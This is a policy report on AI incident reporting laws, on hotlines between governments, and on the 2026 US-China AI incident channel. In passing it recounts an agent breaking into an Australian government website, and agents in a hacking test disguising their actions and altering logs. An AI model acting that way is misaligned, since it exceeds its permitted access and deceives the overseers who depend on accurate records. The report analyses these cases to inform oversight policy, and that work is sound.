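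Two of the five escalations also look poorly supported. The framework counts harm as severe from level 4 on a five-point scale. Gomez and colleagues write that the deepfake and chatbot cases met this threshold once they had grouped the individual harms, but that neither case exceeded level 3 in any single category on the scale's own figures. Both escalations therefore seem to rest on the assessors' judgment that the scale was missing something. They may be right, but relying on their judgment makes the framework look more reliable than it is.

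The paper also cites SB 53 incorrectly. It gives section 1107(d) as the source of the reporting triggers and states that property damage after a theft of weights is enough to require a report. In the law as passed, the triggers are in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, and the duty to report is in section 22757.13(c). Section 1107 is part of the Labor Code and protects whistleblowers. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes property damage, but the definition for company reports doesn't. The duty to report is therefore narrower than the paper suggests, which strengthens its argument that the law too often requires harm before a company must report.

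### The Medicare breach under these rules

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows what the reporting deadline would have been under each rule if the rule had applied and its clock had started on 12 August.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, if the breach was "serious" | 17 August | AI Office |
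| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | None | None |
| China's cyber incident rules | No | None | None |

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of California's four reporting triggers do not apply. The fourth, on deception, would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself. The public record shows that the agent broke into a government website, but not that it hid this from OpenAI. New York's law was not in force, but the result under it would have been the same.

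The Code is the rule most likely to have required OpenAI to report the incident. It explicitly mentions cyberattacks and covers a model's whole lifecycle, including versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. But Services Australia rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal data. It is also uncertain whether the EU rules apply to an incident in Australia, particularly if the agent ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI could have reasonably argued that it didn't have to report.

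None of these rules would have required anyone to tell Australia. The AI Office could have passed on a warning, and OpenAI could have suggested that it do so, since the Code asks companies to recommend what the authorities should do. But the AI Office had no obligation to act on the suggestion. Australia's privacy law would not have helped, because it requires notice only when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and only from the organisation that held the information.

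The deadlines also don't cover the time before discovery. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, so a report filed on California's last permitted day would have arrived up to 69 days after the agent got in. A shorter deadline could even discourage a company from looking closely, because the deadline runs only from when it finds something. The Code partly addresses this by asking companies to follow media reports and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. Such a contact could have helped the moderators of DseWiki in June.

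It is harder to say whether California's law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that some agents disguised their actions and altered logs, which might count as deceiving the developer. The attack began in a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. If the rule did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the attack, 15 days after it linked the attack to its agents.

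### Where to set the threshold

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, available from the New York State Senate, set a lower threshold. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That description fits the Medicare breach fairly well, although OpenAI could have disputed that the breach was evidence of increased risk. The final version replaced this wording with California's narrower definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider effort to align the two laws.

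There were sensible reasons to narrow the range of incidents that must be reported. Agents often do things nobody asked for, and most of these are trivial. Suppose an office receives 40 reports a week and has the staff to assess 30. After ten weeks it has a backlog of 100, and a new report waits more than three weeks before anyone reads it. A report of a serious incident may then reach a foreign government later than it would have under a stricter threshold.

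A report on how an agent got out may also reveal secrets, such as a flaw that other companies haven't fixed or what an unreleased model can do. An office that collects such reports becomes an attractive target for spies. Companies will be even more cautious about reporting if they expect the office to share their reports with a rival country.

A high threshold has the opposite problem. By the time 50 people have died or the damage has reached $1 billion, C's government will know about the incident without A's help and may have decided who was responsible.

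#### What public health does

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and new types of human influenza, even if there is only one case. For any other event, a government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if it judges that at least two of four criteria are met: the event has a serious impact on health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

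An equivalent rule for agents could make stolen weights and agents outside their developer's control always reportable, and use a few short questions to decide which other incidents must be reported. The Medicare breach would probably have qualified under two of the four health questions, because it was unusual and had already crossed a border. Officials could answer those two questions in an afternoon without measuring the damage.

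The health rules also show that a reporting threshold doesn't protect a country from the consequences of reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Other governments will have noticed that prompt reporting led to these bans. A country that promptly reports a runaway agent could face sanctions or restrictions on its AI companies, so a reporting rule needs some assurance about how the recipient will respond.

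#### What financial regulators do

DORA uses several moderate thresholds instead of one extreme one. They include effects on more than 10% of customers or more than 100,000 customers, disruption lasting more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000. A bank can measure most of these within a day. It must send a short first notice within 24 hours, a fuller report within three days of that notice, and a final report about a month later. The first notice can be short because it only has to warn the authorities.

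Under DORA, small incidents that recur within six months and have the same apparent cause can count together as one major incident. Unlike the AI laws, DORA also requires the European financial authorities to notify regulators in other EU countries when an incident matters to those countries. This works between governments that share a court and a parliament, but it would be much harder for the United States and China to agree on.

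Financial regulators also have a method for continuous harm. Banks lose some money to fraud every day, so they watch for losses above an agreed level instead of reporting each theft. Gomez and colleagues propose this for psychological harm from chatbots, which affects many people a little at a time and has no single starting date. The method could also suit minor misbehaviour by agents. A developer might count its agents' attempts to reach forbidden websites and report only when the rate doubles. This would avoid reports of trivial cases, but developers would first have to agree on what to count, and each now chooses its own definitions.

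The usual way to address secrecy and blame is to separate reporting from punishment. Aviation investigators, for example, study near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The European Commission has moved in this direction by clarifying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A victim could still sue over what a report revealed, so companies will probably keep consulting their lawyers before they report.

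Requiring the developer to also tell the affected service directly would remove some of this secrecy problem. Services Australia needed the date, the addresses the agent had used and a description of the flaw in its own website, not an account of how OpenAI's model worked or had been trained. That information would fit on one page, and no government would have to decide whether to forward it.

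## How crisis lines between governments work and what their record shows

No reporting law requires A's government to warn C, so a warning depends on what the two governments have arranged. Rival governments have run crisis lines since 1963, mostly to prevent a nuclear war by mistake. Staff exchange thousands of messages a year on some of these lines, but on others one side has refused the other's request to talk during a crisis.

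### The parts of a crisis line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). The link began as a pair of teleprinters and has always carried text, though films show it as a red telephone.

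The table lists the parts of such a line, with examples from this link and from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the same two countries added in 1987 for routine messages.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical link | Carry messages even if one route fails | A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup |
| Staff | Receive a message at any hour | Three eight-hour shifts a day at the American centre |
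| Authentication | Show who sent the message | Secret keys on tape, which each country handed to the other's embassy |
| Format | Make messages quick to write and hard to misread | A standard layout for each kind of notification |
| Language | Avoid translation errors by the sender | Each side writes in its own language and the recipient translates |
| Test messages | Find faults before an emergency | Contact between the centres' staff every two hours |
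| Route to a decision | Reach someone with authority | A duty to deliver leaders' messages promptly to the head of government |

The backup circuit was a sensible precaution. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

The keys worked as a one-time pad, which is simple enough to do by hand. The sender adds a random number to each letter and the recipient subtracts it. Suppose the message is STOP, or 19, 20, 15, 16 by position in the alphabet, and the key is 11, 3, 20, 25. Adding them and starting again at A after Z gives 4, 23, 9, 15, or DWIO. An eavesdropper learns only the message's length from DWIO, because every four-letter word has a key that would turn it into DWIO. Text that made sense after decoding was also good evidence that the sender held the right tape. The method suited two enemies because neither had to show the other its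 more secret codes.

A fixed message format saves time for both sender and receiver. *NRRC Watch Center*, a State Department description of the American centre, explains that each treaty notification has its own agreed wording and structure, so a computer can translate some of them. The duty officer sends the translation to the agencies concerned. If a message is urgent, the officer phones military and intelligence staff before preparing the written version. By treaty, a Russian speaker must always be on duty. Services Australia, by contrast, received OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

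The last part of the line, the route to a decision, is the easiest to get wrong. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket after notifying Russia's foreign ministry. The notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that are still unknown, and the crews of Russia's early-warning system didn't know what they were looking at. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Russia's risk reduction centre would have passed the notice to the right people, which seems likely because the centre is part of the defence ministry.

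### What leaders used the Moscow line for

The first big test came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently in error, and President Lyndon Johnson sent planes from an aircraft carrier to investigate. According to messages the State Department has since published, he used the line on 8 June to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that this was the planes' only purpose. Without the message, Moscow might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

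The 1963 agreement reserved the line for emergencies but did not define what counted as one. A 1971 agreement committed both countries to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could increase the risk of nuclear war. The two countries added two satellite circuits in 1978 and fax machines in 1986. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, the fax machines could send maps and charts as well as text. Since 2008 the countries have exchanged messages by secure email.

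*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) puts the number of times the line has been used in the dozens. Governments used it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. Some messages were not meant to calm things down. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion went ahead.

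It is hard to tell how much the line helped. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can know how the same crises would have gone without the hotline. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but his department was then asking for money and support to upgrade it. The 1967 message is better evidence, because historians can read it and see what misunderstanding it was meant to prevent. Even so, Moscow might have learned from other sources what the planes were doing.

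### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where officers would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, discuss military doctrine and stay in contact during a nuclear terrorist attack. The centres that the American and Soviet governments agreed to in September 1987 had the much smaller job of sending the notifications that arms control treaties required. Some American commentators suspected President Ronald Reagan's administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports suggesting that the Soviet delegation was responsible instead, because it insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

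The centres opened in April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. According to FAS, a research group, they exchanged 1,800 messages that year under two agreements. By 1997 the American centre was handling 15,000 notifications under 20 agreements, many with countries other than Russia. A typical notification gives advance notice of a missile launch or reports that a missile has moved to another base. Staff don't need a minister's approval to send one, because the treaty specifies what to send and when.

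Staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's usual military link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it. This is the best documented case of the centres being used in a crisis as Nunn and Warner had wanted, and the only one that Gottemoeller and Zhukov give.

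Routine messages continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States kept sending notifications until June, hoping Russia would return. Both sides still promised to report ballistic missile launches. Their staff continued to test the link several times a day, and so had more contact with each other than most other officials in the two governments did.

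#### The cyber arrangements of 2013

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin added cyber incidents to the centres' work, so either country could use the link to ask about hacking that seemed to come from the other's territory. They also arranged for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical information and set up a phone line between a White House official and a counterpart in Moscow.

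Few messages followed. According to figures the American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov, there were 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with a larger group of mostly European countries. In the same six years, the United States and Russia exchanged 12,892 notifications under New START, roughly 500 for every cyber notification. A missile treaty produces something to report every day, whereas the cyber arrangements depend on a government deciding that an incident is worth raising.

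The best-known use was a warning the Obama administration sent Moscow on 31 October 2016 against interfering in the American presidential election. News reports identified the link as the cyber channel, although some popular accounts say it was the leaders' hotline. The administration was threatening a government it already held responsible for hacking, not reporting an accident or asking for help with one. The public record contains no case in which the 2013 arrangements cleared up a mistake.

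### The lines between Washington and Beijing

In April 1998, the United States and China announced a secure phone link between their presidents. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reports that the Pentagon announced a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, on 29 February 2008 after years of talks. In the first test that April, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008), Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his counterpart on becoming minister.

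#### Whether a call needs 48 hours' notice

The military link between the US and China requires 48 hours' notice for ordinary calls, but under rules that the two defence ministries agreed in 2015, either side can request a call during a crisis without advance notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and the two should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the request. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can propose somebody else. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the link requires 48 hours' notice, without making the exception for crisis calls.

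The rules are still too slow for many emergencies. A written refusal after 23 hours would comply with them, and the arrangement is voluntary. But two willing ministers can talk within minutes under the same rules, so the link's record in practice is a better guide to how well it works than the 48-hour figure.

| Year | Event | What happened when Washington called |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Beijing declined a call between the presidents, who spoke about five days later |
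| 2001 | Collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan | No quick contact, but accounts of who called whom differ |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | Nobody picked up; officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | The top American general got through and reassured his counterpart |
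| 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives | The defence secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | Shooting down of a Chinese balloon over the United States | China's defence minister declined the call |

#### The 1999 and 2001 calls

In 1999, Beijing at first declined to arrange a hotline call that the United States had requested, according to Wu's *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008). The call is often described as having gone "unanswered", which wrongly suggests a ringing phone. President Bill Clinton wanted to apologise for the bombing, which had killed three Chinese journalists. He also wanted help with the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in his embassy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). While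 Clinton waited, China's president, Jiang Zemin, took a call from Yeltsin on the line between Moscow and Beijing. *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates Jiang's conversation with Clinton to the night of 14 May, six days after the bombing.

Wu, a Chinese scholar, attributes the delay to Beijing's belief that "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had planned the attack, and to its demands for a formal apology, an investigation and punishment for those responsible. By 14 May Clinton had apologised in public and signed a book of condolence at a meeting with the Chinese ambassador. Jiang took the call only after Clinton had given him some of what he wanted. A better phone line would not have shortened the delay, though a faster apology might have. Wu also thinks Beijing may have settled on its theory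 of the attack too soon.

Accounts of the 2001 collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, differ on what happened afterward. Karson and Koh write that a call on the presidents' line went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland write that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to accept a call from the American ambassador. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* recalls that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. The 12-hour wait and the 12 attempts may both have happened, or they may be one story that changed in the retelling. Chinese officials were slow to talk, but it isn't clear that anybody used the hotline.

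#### Why China declined

American officials noticed early on that the military line between the US and China worked well when nothing was at stake. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, said in *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023) that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

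China's decision-making process is part of the explanation. Freeman and McFarland write that a Chinese official who talked to the Americans without instructions could face accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to respond until the leadership has settled its position. That can take days, whereas an American general may have the authority to discuss an incident on the spot.

Chinese leaders also object to the purpose of the lines. Many of the incidents in the table involved American ships and planes near China, and Beijing wants them to stay away. It believes that hotlines encourage more of these missions by making them safer. Refusing a call can also show anger. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

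These explanations fit the one clear success. In autumn 2020 China thought the United States might be about to attack, so it wanted to hear from General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had helped alert the Pentagon to that fear. China was willing to talk when it needed reassurance, whereas in 1999 and 2023 the United States wanted to explain itself and China saw an advantage in waiting.

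A hotline isn't always necessary. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, before the American and Chinese presidents had a direct link, China announced the dates and places of its missile exercises in advance. The American national security adviser spent a day talking with a visiting Chinese deputy foreign minister. Wu credits China's openness, American restraint and regular contact between the two governments with keeping the crisis from escalating.

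### Duties to notify

A government can ignore a hotline without breaking a promise. Nuclear accidents and epidemics are different, because treaties oblige governments to report them.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires a government to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" if radioactive material from an accident may cross a border and matter for safety there. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply details such as the probable cause, the weather and its protective measures as they become available. Each member also names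 a contact point that other governments can reach at any time.

Under the International Health Regulations, national authorities should assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event meets the reporting threshold described earlier, they have another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), so notification can take up to 72 hours even when a government meets both deadlines. The WHO can also act on news reports or information from other countries. It asks the government concerned to confirm them, and that government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

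| Agreement | What a government must report | Deadline | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement of 1971 | Nuclear weapons incidents that could increase the risk of nuclear war | Immediately | No procedure for outsiders |
| Nuclear accident convention of 1986 | Accidents whose radiation may matter for safety abroad | "Forthwith" | Other countries may detect the radiation, and the IAEA can ask |
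| International Health Regulations | Four named diseases, and events that meet two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO can seek confirmation and warn other countries |

Compliance with the convention has been uneven. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked its members about it, and none reported an accident. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals in Russia, near a large nuclear fuel plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts were too small to endanger health in other countries, so the convention arguably didn't require a report.

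The health deadlines have often had little effect because they start so late. In West Africa's Ebola epidemic, the first patient fell ill around the end of 2013, but Guinea notified the WHO only in March 2014, after doctors had recognised the disease. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019. It asked China to confirm them on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allow for an initial reply. The procedure still had some effect, because the WHO could ask for confirmation without waiting for China to report the cases.

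Governments delay reporting outbreaks partly because they fear the consequences. When South Africa promptly reported Omicron, other countries responded with travel bans. A treaty can include a rule against overreacting, but countries were already supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions under the International Health Regulations, and many imposed them anyway.

### Which features went with use

The risk reduction centres have three features that the American lines to Beijing mostly lack. They carry routine traffic, which keeps staff in practice and shows that the equipment works. They cover a narrow subject, which leaves less to argue about. Their technical staff can pass on a message in an agreed format without first settling their government's position. Karson and Koh draw on these features in their proposal for an AI line, and Ruhl draws on the agreements of 1963 and 1971.

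Several cases don't fit the idea that these features cause governments to use a line. Leaders used the Moscow leaders' line of 1963 even though it had a broad subject and carried no routine business beyond test messages. At one point the Soviet Union asked the United States not to send ordinary communications over it. Chinese staff answered test calls on the Defense Telephone Link, but this did not help in 2023.

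India and Pakistan are another awkward example. Their military operations staff have a hotline, and the two countries have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, the kind of accident a crisis line between nuclear powers is meant for. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had told it immediately.

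The relationship between the governments may matter more than the design of the line. In 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, a Chinese operator refused to connect Kosygin to Mao Zedong. In May 1999, when China's relations with Moscow were good, Jiang declined to talk to Clinton but took Yeltsin's call within days. If relations mainly determine whether governments use a line, the heavy traffic between the risk reduction centres is partly a result of the arms control treaties, because governments willing to sign those treaties had already decided that they wanted to exchange such information.

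The number of cases is also too small to separate these explanations. Almost all the evidence of successful use comes from one pair of countries, and almost all the evidence of refusal from another. The pairs differ in trust, nuclear strength and how their governments make decisions, as well as in the design of their lines. Secrecy biases the sample, because refused calls often reach the newspapers while successful messages may stay classified for decades. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, is also judging a system she helped to use.

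Some features are worth copying even if they never persuade an unwilling government to talk, because they cost little and prevent accidents like the lost notice of 1995. Freeman and McFarland, for example, recommend a text line on which staff can acknowledge a message without giving an official reply, as Ruhl has suggested for China. The duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived while the leadership was still deciding what to say.

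## The AI incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a line for AI incidents, the newest line between the two governments. Each published one sentence about it. Neither has said publicly who will answer, what counts as an incident or when the line will open.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting constructive, Xu and Yang reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans instead wanted a specialised discussion of safety and national security.

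Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says they lapsed mainly because the delegations came from general diplomatic and White House offices with neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. The change of president is a simpler explanation, though both may be true.

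Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement at the time. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly described a narrower plan, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

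On 20 September Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but didn't mention the proposal.

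Four days later China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first since the May agreement. That same morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi stood next to him and called for AI to stay under human control at all times (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

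#### The two statements

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
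| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The U.S. and Chinese texts probably mean the same thing, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, and a channel restricted to such systems would not have covered any incident of 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text doesn't use it, and neither does the short announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

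Otherwise the two sentences on the channel match almost word for word, which suggests officials negotiated them together. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That may mean they intend the AI channel for civilian incidents, but neither sentence excludes military ones.

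#### November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

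The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to AI chips. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), whose report on the meeting doesn't mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

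Back in Washington the next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it, so the public has only Bessent's account. On the same day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not publish any (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

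Trump and Xi confirmed in September that they would meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. By late November neither government had announced that the channel was working, and it was unclear whether officials had held the separate round of talks due that month.

### What the governments have settled

| Point | Public record in late November 2026 |
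|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | In both governments' written statements |
| Continuing talks on risks and benefits | In both governments' written statements |
| A threshold of "serious" or "national security" incidents | Bessent's description only |
| An exchange of testing methods | Bessent's expectation only |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account only |
| Start date | Unpublished |
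| Which incidents trigger an alert, and what the alert contains | Unpublished |
| Agencies, staff, working hours and deadlines for a reply | Unpublished |

Berkowitz noted the day after the announcement that it named no triggers for using the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) added that it gave no start date. The two governments may have settled some of these details privately. Governments have good reasons to keep details such as encryption keys secret, but they would lose little by naming the agency in charge, and a developer that has just found its agent in a Chinese network needs to know whom to call.

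### How to design the channel

The most detailed public proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It published provisional recommendations by Karson and Koh after the May summit and a fuller plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, in September. Ruhl had proposed an AI hotline in 2024, soon after the Geneva talks.

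#### What should trigger an alert

Specialists disagree widely about the threshold. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh would count only events that both endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. *Incident reporting*, a policy memo, proposes numerical thresholds and a 48-hour deadline. The table applies each threshold to the Medicare breach and to an invented case in which a foreign agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers for three hours.

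| Proposal | Threshold | Medicare breach | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo | Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes | Yes |
| Kyle Chan | Serious physical or economic harm | No | Yes |
| Karson and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No | Probably |
| *Incident reporting* | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Probably not | Yes |

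The memo's financial threshold is 5,000 times lower than the $1 billion in California's law, but it would probably still exclude the Medicare breach. Triolo's threshold fits that breach and the freight case best because it doesn't depend on measuring the damage, but it could produce a lot of alerts. Duty staff could handle many of them if most were short and required only confirmation of receipt.

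Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, or similarly critical infrastructure.

#### A new line or an existing one

Ruhl would accept either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. Those lines already work, and using them for AI might make both governments more comfortable with hotlines in general.

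Karson and Koh want a new line because the existing ones lack staff who can judge an AI incident, have no agreed procedures for one, and have a history of going unanswered during disputes. Governments could fix the first two problems on the existing lines by adding qualified staff and agreeing on procedures. A new line might not solve the third, because the decision not to answer comes from the leadership.

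Godek and Elmgren propose making the line part of a permanent forum that would agree on definitions, share routine information, write procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit.

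The maritime agreement has all of these features, but China still cancelled its meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The agreement is therefore better evidence that such a forum can survive for decades than that it will be available in a crisis.

#### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh think a civilian host is less likely to be cut off in a political dispute. They suggest two agencies for the American side: the State Department, which already runs a nuclear risk reduction centre, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under agreements with the main American developers. They suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, for the Chinese side. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical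 expertise, so the regulator could also take the lead.

Asia Society doubts that either government is ready, because few people in either have both authority and an understanding of the models. CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. China has no agency with clear power to assess the risks of advanced models. Bessent has led the American side so far, but the Treasury doesn't usually have a major role in AI policy and his staff is small.

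These weaknesses matter more for setting common safety rules than for passing on an alert. A duty officer needs the phone number of someone at the developer who can withdraw a model, but doesn't need the power to withdraw it themselves. CAISI probably has those numbers, since it already works with the developers.

Military incidents are harder to handle through a civilian office. Ruhl imagines an American drone that loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea. The American military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart immediately that the drone's actions were unintended, and a civilian office might only delay the message. Godek and Elmgren would send such cases through the existing defence lines, adapted for AI. This division seems reasonable, provided the civilian office can reach the military quickly. Otherwise, soldiers guarding a network may respond to an intrusion before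 they hear that it was an accident.

#### Voluntary or binding

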